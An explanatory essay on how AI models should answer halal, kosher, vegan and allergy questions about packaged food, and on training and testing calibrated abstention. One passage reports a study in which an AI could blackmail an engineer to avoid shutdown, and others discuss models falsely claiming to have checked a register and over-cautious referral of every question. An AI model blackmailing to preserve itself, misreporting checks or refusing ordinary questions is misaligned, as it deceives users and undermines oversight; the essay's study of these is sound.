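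"Always check the label" is the opposite mistake, because it leaves all the work to the user. It is also useless here, since the user has just sent a photograph of the label and the label doesn't contain the answer. Many of the harmful answers in Zhou and colleagues' study of vegan nutrition were similarly vague.

Telling the user to check the label is good advice when the assistant also says what to look for. If someone with a milk allergy asks about a brand without showing the packet, the assistant might write: "The maker's site lists no milk, but check your packet for milk in the ingredients and for a 'may contain milk' warning." The assistant can't see the packet, but the user now knows which words on it would change the answer.

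### The parts of a good answer

The first sentence should give the verdict, or say that there isn't one, because some users will read no further. If a reply opens with a paragraph on the history of emulsifiers and ends with "so it's unclear", a user may stop at "E471 is a common and widely used additive" and miss the uncertainty.

The assistant should next state the fact that decides the answer, or the missing fact that would decide it. Usually one fact matters most. A packet may have five mildly doubtful ingredients, but the user needs to know which one prevents a yes. If a second ingredient would still prevent a yes after the first was resolved, the assistant should mention it too. Otherwise the user may phone the maker about the emulsifier, hear that it's from palm oil, and buy biscuits whose flavouring contains alcohol.

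The reply should then give the source and its date. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, where a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the approved answer gives the estimate's date and the site it came from, while the faulty one repeats an older census figure from memory. A kosher listing can change much faster than a population. A citation such as "OU Kosher's product search, today" lets the user judge the evidence and repeat the search next month. If the assistant is relying on memory, it should say so.

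The answer should end with a next step the user can take now, such as "Ask the maker what the E471 is made from," rather than something vague like "do further research." If there is a certified packet on the same shelf, buying that one may be the easiest step.

These parts fit into three or four sentences. Two may be enough for a clear no, because a user who learns that a sausage contains pork doesn't need a helpline number.

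### Four answers for one packet

Suppose the assistant has a clear photograph of the biscuits described earlier and has found no entry for them in the registers that matter to each user. It could then write these replies.

The assistant could tell the Muslim, "I can't tell whether these are halal. The E471 could come from plant or animal fat, and the label doesn't give its source or list what is in the flavouring. I found no entry for them on JAKIM's halal portal today. You could ask the maker about both ingredients, including whether the flavouring contains alcohol, or choose a packet with a halal mark you trust."

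The assistant could tell the observant Jew, "I can't confirm that these are kosher. The packet has no kosher mark, and I found no entry in OU Kosher's product search today. Plant-based ingredients wouldn't be enough to make them kosher, because the equipment matters too. The simplest choice is a packet with a mark you accept."

The assistant could tell a vegan, "The label doesn't show whether these are vegan. 'Vegetable' describes the shortening, but the E471 could come from animal fat. You could ask the maker about the E471 and the flavouring. The milk warning is about accidental traces, which many vegans accept."

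The assistant could tell the person with a milk allergy, "No, don't eat these. The packet warns that they may contain milk. Look for biscuits sold as free from milk, and read the ingredients and warnings on that packet too."

The allergic user's answer leaves out the E471, which would only distract from the warning.

A poor reply to the Muslim user might read: "Great news! These biscuits are probably halal, since they're made with vegetable shortening and contain no pork or alcohol. However, recipes can vary and scholars may differ. Always check the label and consult a religious authority if you're unsure. Ultimately, the choice is yours."

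The reply's first sentence says yes when nobody has established that, and "great news" makes it sound firmer. The reply applies "vegetable" to the whole product, though the word describes only the shortening. It claims the product contains "no pork or alcohol" only because those words aren't on the label. It doesn't mention the E471, so the user couldn't ask the maker a useful question. An imam can't know what a bakery buys, and the disagreement among scholars is unrelated to the missing information. The final sentence treats an obligation the user has accepted as a matter of taste.

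The answer opens with a false "yes." Every later sentence might pass as caution, but none corrects that error, so adding more like them wouldn't help.

### When the user hasn't said why they ask

Any of these four people might ask "Can I eat this?", and so might someone with coeliac disease or someone whose food is past its best-before date. In Kadous and colleagues' test, models gave much better advice when the user had stated their faith, so it helps to know why the user is asking, but the assistant needn't ask every time.

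In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A model asked about colleges in Rochester should assume the user means the city in New York and say so. A model asked for the roster of "the Giants" may ask which team the user means, because several are plausible. Questions about food are usually closer to the second case, and mistakes in answering them do more harm. An assistant shouldn't assume that a user has no allergy just because most people don't.

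If the answer would be the same for everyone likely to ask, a clarifying question only causes delay. A dessert that lists pork gelatine and milk is unsuitable for all four of the people above. The assistant can name both ingredients straight away and let the user decide whether either matters.

The assistant can give two or three answers if they fit into a sentence or so. If a user asks "Is this dairy-free?", it might reply, "It lists no milk ingredients, but it carries a 'may contain milk' warning, so it isn't suitable for someone with a milk allergy." This answers a vegan's question and protects a user with a milk allergy, without either having to explain why they asked.

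When the answers differ too much for that, the assistant should ask about the user's needs, and it can include what it already knows. For the biscuits it could write: "There's a 'may contain milk' warning and an emulsifier that may come from animal fat. Is there anything you avoid, or any allergy I should know about?" A user who never replies still gets both facts. The question also lets the user decide how much to disclose. Asking "Are you Muslim?" would be more intrusive and less useful, since Muslims differ over which certificates and rulings they accept.

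An assistant should not guess a user's religion from their name. A user called Yusuf may be a Christian or an atheist, or he may be a Muslim whose question is about his daughter's nut allergy. It is easier to overlook the opposite error of assuming that a user is not Muslim. If the assistant mentioned the animal fat only to people with Muslim names, a convert called Emily would not hear about it. OpenAI illustrated the general point in 2025 with two students, Mike and Maria, who should get the same mark for the same proof.

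The assistant gains little by guessing from a user's name, even if the guess would often be right and would spare the user a question. It can tell anyone in half a sentence that an emulsifier's origin is unknown, and it can't tell from a name which authorities a person follows. If the guess is wrong, the user may not notice that the answer relied on it, and so won't know to correct it.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes new rules in the October 2026 Spec on memories and earlier conversations. Under these rules, a model should separate what the user stated from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. So the assistant shouldn't record a user as Muslim because they once wanted a halal recipe for a dinner guest. If a user wrote last month that they keep kosher, the assistant can use that and say so: "You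 mentioned that you keep kosher, so I checked for a kosher listing." The user can then correct the assistant if they are asking for someone else.

The same rules cover where such information may appear. Cornelißen gives the Spec's example of a woman who has told the model she is pregnant. A draft message to her colleagues must not reveal this. Religion and allergies call for similar care. An assistant drafting a note to an office caterer can ask for the full ingredient list without saying why the user wants it, unless the user is happy to explain. If the user has a severe allergy, the kitchen needs to know, so the assistant should suggest mentioning it and let the user decide.

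### When the user wants a plain yes

Some users will reply, "I don't need an essay. Yes or no?" The explanation is often too long, and the assistant should cut it but keep the verdict and any fact the user needs to get a real answer. For example, it can say, "I can't say yes. The source of the E471 isn't on the label." For the milk allergy, "No" is enough.

The assistant must not choose a side just to fit the format of the question. In an example from a 2025 OpenAI document, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply flips an imaginary coin and lands on yes. That is harmless when it's understood to be a game, but a person asking about gelatine would decide what to eat based on the answer. In the same document, OpenAI told models that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

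A user's impatient tone might justify dropping a polite "as far as I can tell", but it doesn't authorise a false yes. The 2025 text classed its advice on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, which context alone can override. Only explicit instructions could override its stronger rule against misleading people. OpenAI did allow a model to invent government statistics for a satirist, who knows that the figures are made up. Someone who demands a yes about a packet of biscuits wants it because they expect it to be true.

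When a user pushes back, the assistant should check whether they have added new evidence. "I rang the bakery and they use palm oil" is new evidence about the E471, so the answer may change if the user accepts the maker's word and the flavouring is also settled. "My friends all eat these" usually isn't new evidence, unless the friends have checked something. In Kadous and colleagues' test, models sometimes retracted correct advice merely because the user insisted. The assistant should keep its verdict unless it can name a new fact about the food.

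Repeating the whole explanation each time the user pushes for a definite answer would be irritating and might suggest that the answer is negotiable. A second reply can be shorter and offer a next step without changing the answer: "It's still not confirmed, for the same reason. Do you want me to write the question to the maker?"

Sometimes the user decides to eat the biscuits anyway. The assistant has given them the relevant fact, and an adult's own observance is their decision. The new Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The assistant should not lecture the user or offer reassurance such as "I'm sure it's fine". If the user has a serious milk allergy, one more plain sentence about the danger is justified, because they may have misread the warning.

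A developer might also build a halal scanner on a language model and instruct it to return only "yes" or "no". Every doubtful product would then get a falsely certain answer. The 2025 Spec covers a milder conflict, in which a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The approved reply briefly mentions the limit and gives the distance in kilometres. A scanner with no room for such a note needs a third result, such as "not confirmed", with the missing fact beside it.

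## How can a model be trained to answer this way?

A developer could put all this advice into an assistant's instructions, but that alone may not stop the assistant guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, let eleven leading models answer "I don't know" to questions in mathematics, medicine and science. They told the models how many points a wrong answer would lose and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of the questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong, even when a mistake lost them 100 points. Threats had much more effect on some models in Atif and colleagues' test of Islamic law, but the effect differed between English and Arabic. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that models learn to guess in training, so developers have to change how they train them.

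Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, they shape how it replies, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Why guessing pays

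*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces confident errors to both stages of training. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. In the paper's example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Which fat a bakery's supplier uses to make its E471 is a similar fact, and for most bakeries it probably appears nowhere in the training text.

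Post-training could teach the model to admit such gaps, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for abstaining. Guessing scores even better on food questions, because they have few possible answers. If 80 per cent of the biscuits in a test are halal, a model that always says yes scores 80 per cent without reading any labels.

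Human raters can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a scoring model trained on their choices learns the same preference. A rater could easily prefer "Great news! These biscuits are probably halal" to "I can't tell whether these are halal."

Web search doesn't remove the incentive. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

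### Setting the bar with a reward

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each test and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. Other researchers have used the same kind of scoring in training. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so it scores better than abstaining only when p is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 per cent when k is 1, 90 per cent when k is 9 and 99 per cent when k is 99.

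The developer can work out k from the costs discussed earlier. In that example, a false yes did 100 units of harm, a false no did 5 and a referral did 1. Measured against a referral, a right answer saves the user 1 unit. A false yes also saves that unit but does 100 units of harm, so it scores −99, and a false no scores −4 by the same reasoning:

| Reply | Score if the food complies | Score if it does not |
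|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | −99 |
| No | −4 | +1 |
| Referral | 0 | 0 |

Under these scores, answering yes is worthwhile only when the chance that the food complies is above 99 per cent, and answering no is worthwhile only when it is below 20 per cent, the same thresholds as in the earlier calculation.

The scorer also has to decide which yes answers count as correct. Suppose the label doesn't give the source of the E471, the model answers yes, and the bakery turns out to use palm oil. The scorer should still treat the answer as a false yes, because nobody had established that the biscuits were halal and rewarding the answer would train the model to guess.

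A referral is the correct answer for such a packet, and arguably deserves a positive score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar reward on general knowledge. The model attempted each training question 256 times, and if every attempt failed, one version of the reward gave +1 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for anything else. With food, the developer could base the reward on the evidence instead of the model's failures, giving +1 for a referral whenever neither the label nor a register settles the question.

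### What happened to errors and coverage

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models with scores of +1, 0 and −1. These are the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four sets of difficult factual questions that it answered from memory. The last column is the model's coverage, the share of questions to which it gave a definite answer:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
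| None, only a prompt | 22.7% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Abstaining scored the same as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99.2% |
| Examples of saying "I don't know" | 9.8% | 11.3% | 21.1% |
| Scores of +1, 0 and −1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.5% |

With ordinary scoring, shown in the second row, the model got more answers right, but it almost stopped abstaining and made more mistakes than before. For the third row, the researchers trained the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer. It made few mistakes but lost more than half of its right answers. With the three-way reward, the model made about as many mistakes as with that method and gave nearly twice as many right answers.

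Even so, only 59 per cent of the model's definite answers were right after the three-way training. That is consistent with a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50 per cent, but it is too low for someone who keeps kosher. For the model trained on examples of abstaining, the figure was only 46 per cent, so a model that seldom gives a definite answer can still be wrong about half the time when it does.

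Mohamadi and colleagues tried larger penalties when training a small model on hard mathematics problems. With no penalty, the model got 11.4 per cent wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut the errors to 6.25 per cent and still left 87.6 per cent of the answers right. With a penalty of 10, the model got 2.75 per cent wrong and abstained on 34 per cent. About 96 per cent of its definite answers were then right, above the 91 per cent that a penalty of 10 requires. The same trade-off appeared on medical questions, including a set the model hadn't trained on.

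An abstention can also be a signal to try again. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question each time the model abstained, which raised its accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. Trying again can help with a puzzle because the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but it can't reveal where the E471 in the biscuits came from. When Phadungsaksawasdi and colleagues asked ChatGPT again for products without an allergen, they couldn't trace the ingredients of a third of the extra products it named.

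### When a large penalty backfires

A 99 per cent confidence threshold needs a penalty of 99 for wrong answers, far above the penalties that worked in these experiments. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, but their puzzle model stopped answering at 20. At 10, it abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but this fell to 10 per cent by step 300.

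Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A model that answers nearly everything loses points under a heavy penalty, so training pushes it towards abstaining. Part of that push applies to every question, including those it would get right. As the model answers less often, it gets less feedback that some of its answers were correct. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades at the same rate. The average score rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement while the model stops answering.

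The proof covers simplified models and only partly settles the question for ordinary language models. But Che and colleagues also saw the collapse in a real model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve. One condition for the collapse is that answering everything loses points on average. With a penalty of 99, any model that is right less than 99 per cent of the time meets this condition.

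A common training method can also cancel the penalty. It compares the scores of a group of replies and divides the differences by the spread of the scores. If seven of eight replies refer the user and one wrongly says yes, scoring −99, the wrong yes gets an adjusted score of only about −2.6. A penalty of 1 would give the same adjusted score, and a right yes gets about +2.6. So when definite answers are rare, training favours saying yes whenever the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, even if the developer set the penalty to require 99 per cent.

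Che and colleagues recommend separating the model's confidence from its decision whether to answer. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. It scores 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. The average score is highest when the reported confidence matches the model's chance of being right. For example, if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, reporting 0.9 scores 0.91 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.90 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75. The assistant compares its confidence with a threshold only when it talks to users. In their experiments, this method raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

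This would suit food questions, because one assistant could require 95 per cent confidence for one user and 99.9 per cent for another. But food decisions depend on confidence levels near the top of the scale, where the score penalises overconfidence only weakly. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but reports 99 loses less than 0.01 points on average, although, as in the earlier example of poor calibration, the expected harm from each yes is ten times what the reported confidence implies. A logarithmic score would be a better choice because it penalises near-certain mistakes much more heavily. The evidence for confidence reports is also mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their own abstention reward did better than a model trained to state its confidence whenever errors were penalised.

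Another approach is to state the confidence threshold in the prompt and train one model to follow it. This has been difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that was trained with a random threshold in each question but still abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. In the version Mohamadi and colleagues tried, the model responded in the right direction, but weakly. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that teaches models to adapt to a stated target.

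These methods are unlikely to teach a model to meet the 99.99 per cent threshold that the earlier example required for a severe allergy. A model at that level makes one mistake in 10,000 answers, so even a large training set would contain too few mistakes to learn from. For allergies, developers would do better to train the assistant to always report the allergens and warnings on the label and never call a food safe based on its own estimate.

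### What the halal label study adds

Fauzan and colleagues trained programs on food labels. Their results suggest that giving a program better information about the label can help more than increasing the penalty for its mistakes.

Only 277 of the researchers' 3,199 ingredient lists came from real products, which they found in the public database Open Food Facts. They generated the other 91.3 per cent from ten templates. Their own rule-based program labelled every list as halal, doubtful or forbidden. The program split each list at commas and semicolons and looked for forbidden ingredients. It then checked whether each dual-origin ingredient had an acceptable source stated in the same part of the list.

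The simple classifiers that labelled 13 to 22 per cent of the forbidden and doubtful products as halal used only words and word pairs. The researchers gave some models 16 extra numbers from the rule-based program, such as how many dual-origin ingredients had no stated source. The table compares logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with two neural networks. DistilBERT is a small language model, and Halal-NeSyNet, the researchers' own system, combines DistilBERT with the 16 numbers.

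| Model | Accuracy | Forbidden or doubtful products passed as halal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words only | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Logistic regression with the rule-based numbers | 94.5% | 3.5% |
| DistilBERT, text only | 93.7% | 6.6% |
| Halal-NeSyNet with an extra penalty | 97.0% | 4.7% |
| Halal-NeSyNet without the penalty | 97.5% | 4.6% |

The most elaborate system had the highest accuracy, but the simple method with the same 16 numbers labelled fewer non-halal products as halal. The extra penalty, which applied when the network leaned towards halal for a non-halal product, made no real difference to those errors and didn't improve accuracy in any of the five runs. Fauzan and colleagues set the penalty's strength in advance and didn't tune it, so a better-chosen strength might have helped.

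This doesn't contradict the experiments on abstention, where the penalty made abstaining worthwhile. In the halal study, "doubtful" was already one of the three possible correct answers, so ordinary training penalized the network for calling a doubtful product halal even without the extra penalty.

Better information also let the three-way warehouse sorting described earlier clear more products. Although 52 per cent of the products were halal, logistic regression on words alone cleared just 22 per cent, all correctly. With the 16 numbers added, it cleared 43 per cent, and about 1 per cent of those were not halal.

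Unfamiliar wording caused errors in both directions. When the researchers left the gelatine template out of training, Halal-NeSyNet classified 68 per cent of the halal products with gelatine as forbidden. When they left out the ginger beer template, it classified 66 per cent of the doubtful products as halal. The researchers suspect that words like "non-alcoholic" caused the second error. Logistic regression with the 16 numbers made these mistakes only 1.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

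The comparison was biased toward the 16 numbers, though, because the program that produced them also produced the correct answers, and it read the lists before the researchers replaced some of the wording with unfamiliar synonyms. An assistant working from a real photograph would not have this help, but it would probably need less, because current models understand word order far better than any of these classifiers. Assistants also write sentences, search and ask questions, so the error rates and the failure of the penalty may not apply to them.

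Fauzan and colleagues wrote 180 sets of three ingredient lists that differ only in the stated source of one ingredient. A developer could easily reuse this design to train an assistant. For example, three lists for the same biscuits might all include "vegetable shortening", but one would add "E471 (vegetable)", another "E471 (from pork fat)" and the third plain "E471". An assistant that takes the word "vegetable" to mean that every ingredient is plant-based would get at least one of the three wrong.

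### Training a model to look things up

A model that has learned to abstain is more useful if it can also consult evidence. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with retrieved passages added to each question. After training, wrong answers from their second model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 54 to 19 per cent, and right answers rose from 38 to 44 per cent. Without the passages, the same training reduced errors by a similar amount, but right answers stayed at about 31 per cent. The researchers supplied the passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to search when it should.

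To train a model to check a kosher register rather than answer from memory, a developer could give it a copy of the register and change the copy between questions. The same chocolate biscuits might be listed as dairy in one version, as pareve in another and not at all in a third. The model could be right every time by opening the register, but would often be wrong if it relied on memory. If the register never changed, the model might memorise it, and its answers would go out of date as products changed.

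The copies should include the difficulties of real registers, such as two drinks with nearly the same name, an expired certificate, or a "NO" that only means the manufacturer sent too little information. Sometimes the register should fail to load, so the model learns to say it couldn't check.

The developer should score the model's reply by comparing it with the register entry. If searching alone earned points, the model could collect them by opening the register and ignoring the entry. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a similar reward, which checks the model's answers against retrieved text. A reply earns 1 point if it is correct or admits uncertainty, and nothing if it is wrong. The model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22 to 40 per cent on one test and from 49 to 61 per cent on another.

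For status questions, the scorer should also check the model's search log. If the model writes "I checked OU Kosher's list today" without having opened it, the reply should lose as many points as one that wrongly says yes, even if the biscuits are kosher. The user would be relying on a check that the model never made.

### Training on reasons

A model may learn more from examples that explain the answer than from examples that only give it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about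 3 per cent.

A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with far less text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, while examples that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the audit result. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

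A developer could apply this to food by training a model on full explanations. "I can't tell whether these are halal" is correct for the biscuits, but the model might learn from it only to express doubt about biscuits. If the answer adds that "vegetable" describes only the shortening and that E471 can come from animal fat, the model can learn a reason that also applies to the glycerin on a cereal's raisins. As a counterpart to the advice examples, the developer could include questions from people who must answer others, such as a caterer who asks how to label an uncertified dessert for Muslim guests.

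Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents taught Claude facts about its principles better than question-and-answer examples did. By analogy, a developer might use articles to teach what E471 is or how the Sunni schools differ on shellfish, and conversations to teach how to use that knowledge. Because a model can learn a bad reason as easily as a good one, experts would have to check both the articles and the conversations.

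These experiments were about blackmail and sabotage, and researchers at Anthropic differ on how far such training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues, and writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to give Claude a particular character often affect it only in a limited range of situations. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. An assistant could therefore give the right explanation about E471 but have based its answer on something else, perhaps the brand name.

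*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more hopeful results. AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of those problems already had good public tests, which status questions lack, so it is safer to plan around Lindsey's warning. A developer who has trained an assistant on halal packets shouldn't assume that it will be equally careful about kosher restaurants, and should include examples of both.

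### Over-caution

The most likely side effect of this training is an assistant that refers nearly every question elsewhere, perhaps even one about plain rice. Several of the models above moved in that direction, including the one that lost more than half of its right answers after learning to say "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining seem to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they cut wrong answers considerably without badly reducing performance, especially in larger models.

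The training set also needs plenty of questions with a clear yes or no answer. If nine in ten packets in it are doubtful, a model can do well by referring every time. Under Wei and colleagues' method, when at least one reply in a group is right, an abstention scores below it, and training makes abstaining less likely. When every other reply is wrong, the abstention scores best and becomes more likely. Clear questions therefore teach the model when to answer, provided it sometimes gets them right.

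The most useful examples look doubtful but have a clear answer. Each of these could appear beside a similar case in which caution is correct:

| Clear case | Similar case that needs caution |
|---|---|
| A Muslim asks about fresh pineapple: yes | A pineapple drink with an unspecified flavouring |
| A Muslim asks about sweets with gelatine that a halal register lists: yes, with the entry | The same sweets with no certificate |
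| An observant Jew asks about crackers listed as pareve that carry a milk warning: still pareve | Uncertified crackers with the same warning |
| A vegan asks about bread that lists E471 and has a registered vegan trademark: yes | The same bread without the trademark |
| A Muslim asks about a pork sausage: no, without a referral | A chicken sausage with no sign of how the bird died |

A model trained without the cases on the left might learn to refuse whenever it sees "gelatine" or "may contain", much as Halal-NeSyNet rejected halal gelatine that it hadn't seen in training. If the cases on the right were missing instead, it might learn to ignore these words.

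The scoring can also discourage referrals to the wrong person. Under the simple scheme, "consult a religious authority" scores zero, the same as "ask the maker what the E471 is made from", though only the maker can find out. A referral to someone who can't answer should score below zero, because it wastes the user's time.

Training an assistant to resist pressure carries a similar risk. The assistant should keep its answer when a user merely insists, but if it does so in every training conversation with a persistent user, it may learn to ignore what users tell it. In some of these conversations, the user should therefore return with real evidence, such as a new photograph showing a halal mark or an email from the bakery about its emulsifier, and the training should reward the assistant for checking the evidence and changing its answer.

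## How can this behaviour be tested?

An assistant trained in this way might still say yes too easily, or it might refer everyone to a scholar, so a test must check for both faults. The test needs hundreds of real products, because a model can explain E471 correctly and still misread the label of a product that contains it. A small team could build such a test with help from certifying bodies and from reviewers in each community.

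### The items and their right answers

Each test item consists of a question, the evidence a user would have (usually a photograph of the packet), a country and a date. The team should record the right answer, and who decided it, before testing any model on the item.

| Item | Who sets the right answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A product with a current register entry | The certifying body, through its dated entry | Yes, with the product's category |
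| A product that lost its certificate or changed its recipe | The certifying body's notice, or the new label | Depends on the production date |
| An uncertified product with a dual-origin ingredient and no stated source | A food chemist and a reviewer from the tradition | Cannot be determined; ask the maker |
| Fresh pineapple, or a pork sausage | A reviewer from the tradition | A plain yes or no |
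| Mussels, or sweets with certified pig gelatine | An authority from each side | Depends on whose rulings the user follows |

The Vegan Society can set the correct answers for products that carry its trademark, and manufacturers can supply the facts about other vegan items. A dietitian or an allergy specialist should set the correct answers about allergies. For most packaged foods, the correct answer would then give the ingredients and warnings on the label without calling the food safe.

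The answer key must include "cannot be determined" as a possible right answer. If it allowed only yes and no, the test would reward guessing about the unexplained E471 and count a correct abstention as wrong. As in training, a yes is wrong even if the maker turns out to use palm oil. The team should still ask the maker and keep the reply hidden, because it will help them check the model's confidence later.

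The items also have to be hard to tell apart by style. If every undetermined packet came from a small bakery and every certified one from a famous brand, a model could score well from the brand alone. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, which uses 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, such as how many eggs tigers lay and how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. A food test could pair two biscuits from the same brand, only one of which is in the register.

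For products in a register, graders should check the date the assistant gives as well as the verdict. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on facts that change over time. Their scores fell by 21.7 per cent on average when they also had to date the fact correctly. If an assistant gives the wrong date for a kosher listing, the user could miss that the certificate has lapsed.

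Tests should have the model write its own reply instead of choosing from a list, because a shopper doesn't give an assistant four options. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on Islamic finance in Arabic, partly with 2,000 questions taken from published fatwas. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer from four options 64 per cent of the time, but its written answers to the same questions averaged 1.4 out of 10. GPT-5 did well on both, with 91 per cent and 8.1. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right.

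### Changing one detail at a time

A model may get an item right for the wrong reason, perhaps because it memorized the product in training. The team can check by asking again with one detail changed.

Testers can check whether a model reads the label properly by changing the stated source of an ingredient and giving credit only when the model gets every version right. In the study by Fauzan and colleagues, one simple classifier judged 72 per cent of such lists correctly but got all three lists in a set right only 26 per cent of the time.

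The team can vary the date and country in the same way. The Selah Beverages drinks lost their certification on 26 September 2025, so two photographs of a bottle, one showing a production date before that day and the other a date after it, should get different answers. A chocolate bar may be certified in one country before it is certified in another.

Testers should also ask each question with and without a line such as "I keep kosher". Kadous and colleagues included a line about the user's faith in the user's message but hid it from the graders, so that no model could score higher just because it had been told the user's faith. If a food question doesn't mention the user's observance, a good reply either asks about it or mentions the facts that would matter to the people likely to ask.

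After the first reply, the user can press the model to say yes. Kadous and colleagues used six kinds of pressure: asking the model to leave religion out, insisting, misquoting a religious authority, citing a good cause, flattering the model and making a personal appeal. In a food test, the user might write "My imam says E471 is always fine" or "My daughter will cry if she can't have one."

A food test should report the share of correct first answers that the model retracts after a user pushes back, because the average change in score can be misleading. In Kadous and colleagues' results, scores fell further under pressure when the model knew the user's faith, even though models were less likely to retract a correct answer. Knowing the faith had produced more correct first answers, so there were more to retract. As in training, some of the users should return with real evidence instead of pressure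 alone.

Asking in several languages matters because the models that Atif and colleagues tested declined far more questions in one language than in another. Native speakers need to check the translations, and someone who knows the law should check the legal terms. The Arabic word *wajib* has a specific meaning in the Hanafi school, while other schools use it as a synonym for *fard*, a duty. Some labels should be in a language the user can't read, because travellers encounter such labels. Ingredients should also appear under different names, since Arief notes that a label may use codes such as E441 for gelatine.

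Assistants should be tested both with and without web search. Xie and colleagues tested nine models both ways, all older than today's leading assistants. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 56 to 69 per cent, but the models correctly abstained on only 48 per cent of unanswerable ones, down from 55. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped 33 points. The other eight dropped two or three points on average. All the models did badly when a question lacked a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. With search, they handled only 22 per cent of these questions correctly. "Are mussels halal?" also lacks a necessary detail, because the answer depends on which school of Islamic law the user follows.

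The team should give every model the same saved web pages so that the comparison is fair. Some of these pages should be out of date, such as a press release about a kosher hotel kitchen that has since closed. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that placing an outdated passage before a question made models more likely to give the outdated answer. A second run on the live web would show whether the assistant can find and open the real registers.

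### What to measure

The false-yes rate is the share of items that don't justify a yes but get one. The team should report it separately for forbidden foods and for undetermined ones, because a model that never approves pork may still approve every unexplained emulsifier, and one combined figure wouldn't show the difference.

The false-no rate is the share of compliant items that the model classifies as forbidden or unsafe. If the model classifies a packet of undetermined status as haram, the team should count that separately, because nobody knows whether the packet is halal.

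Coverage shows whether the model has become too cautious. Higher coverage isn't always better, because if the status of a third of the items can't be determined, a perfect assistant would answer only 67 per cent. Coverage is clearer when reported only for items that have a definite answer, where the ideal is 100 per cent.

To measure calibration, the team can ask the model to give its confidence in a separate field that the user wouldn't see, then compare that confidence with how often the model is right. For unexplained ingredients, the team can check the model's guesses against the makers' hidden replies.

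Referrals need their own score, so the answer key should list the right contact for each item, such as the manufacturer for an unexplained E471 or Star-K for a suspicious Star-K symbol. A referral should fail if it gives the wrong contact, gives an organisation that doesn't exist, or doesn't tell the user what to ask.

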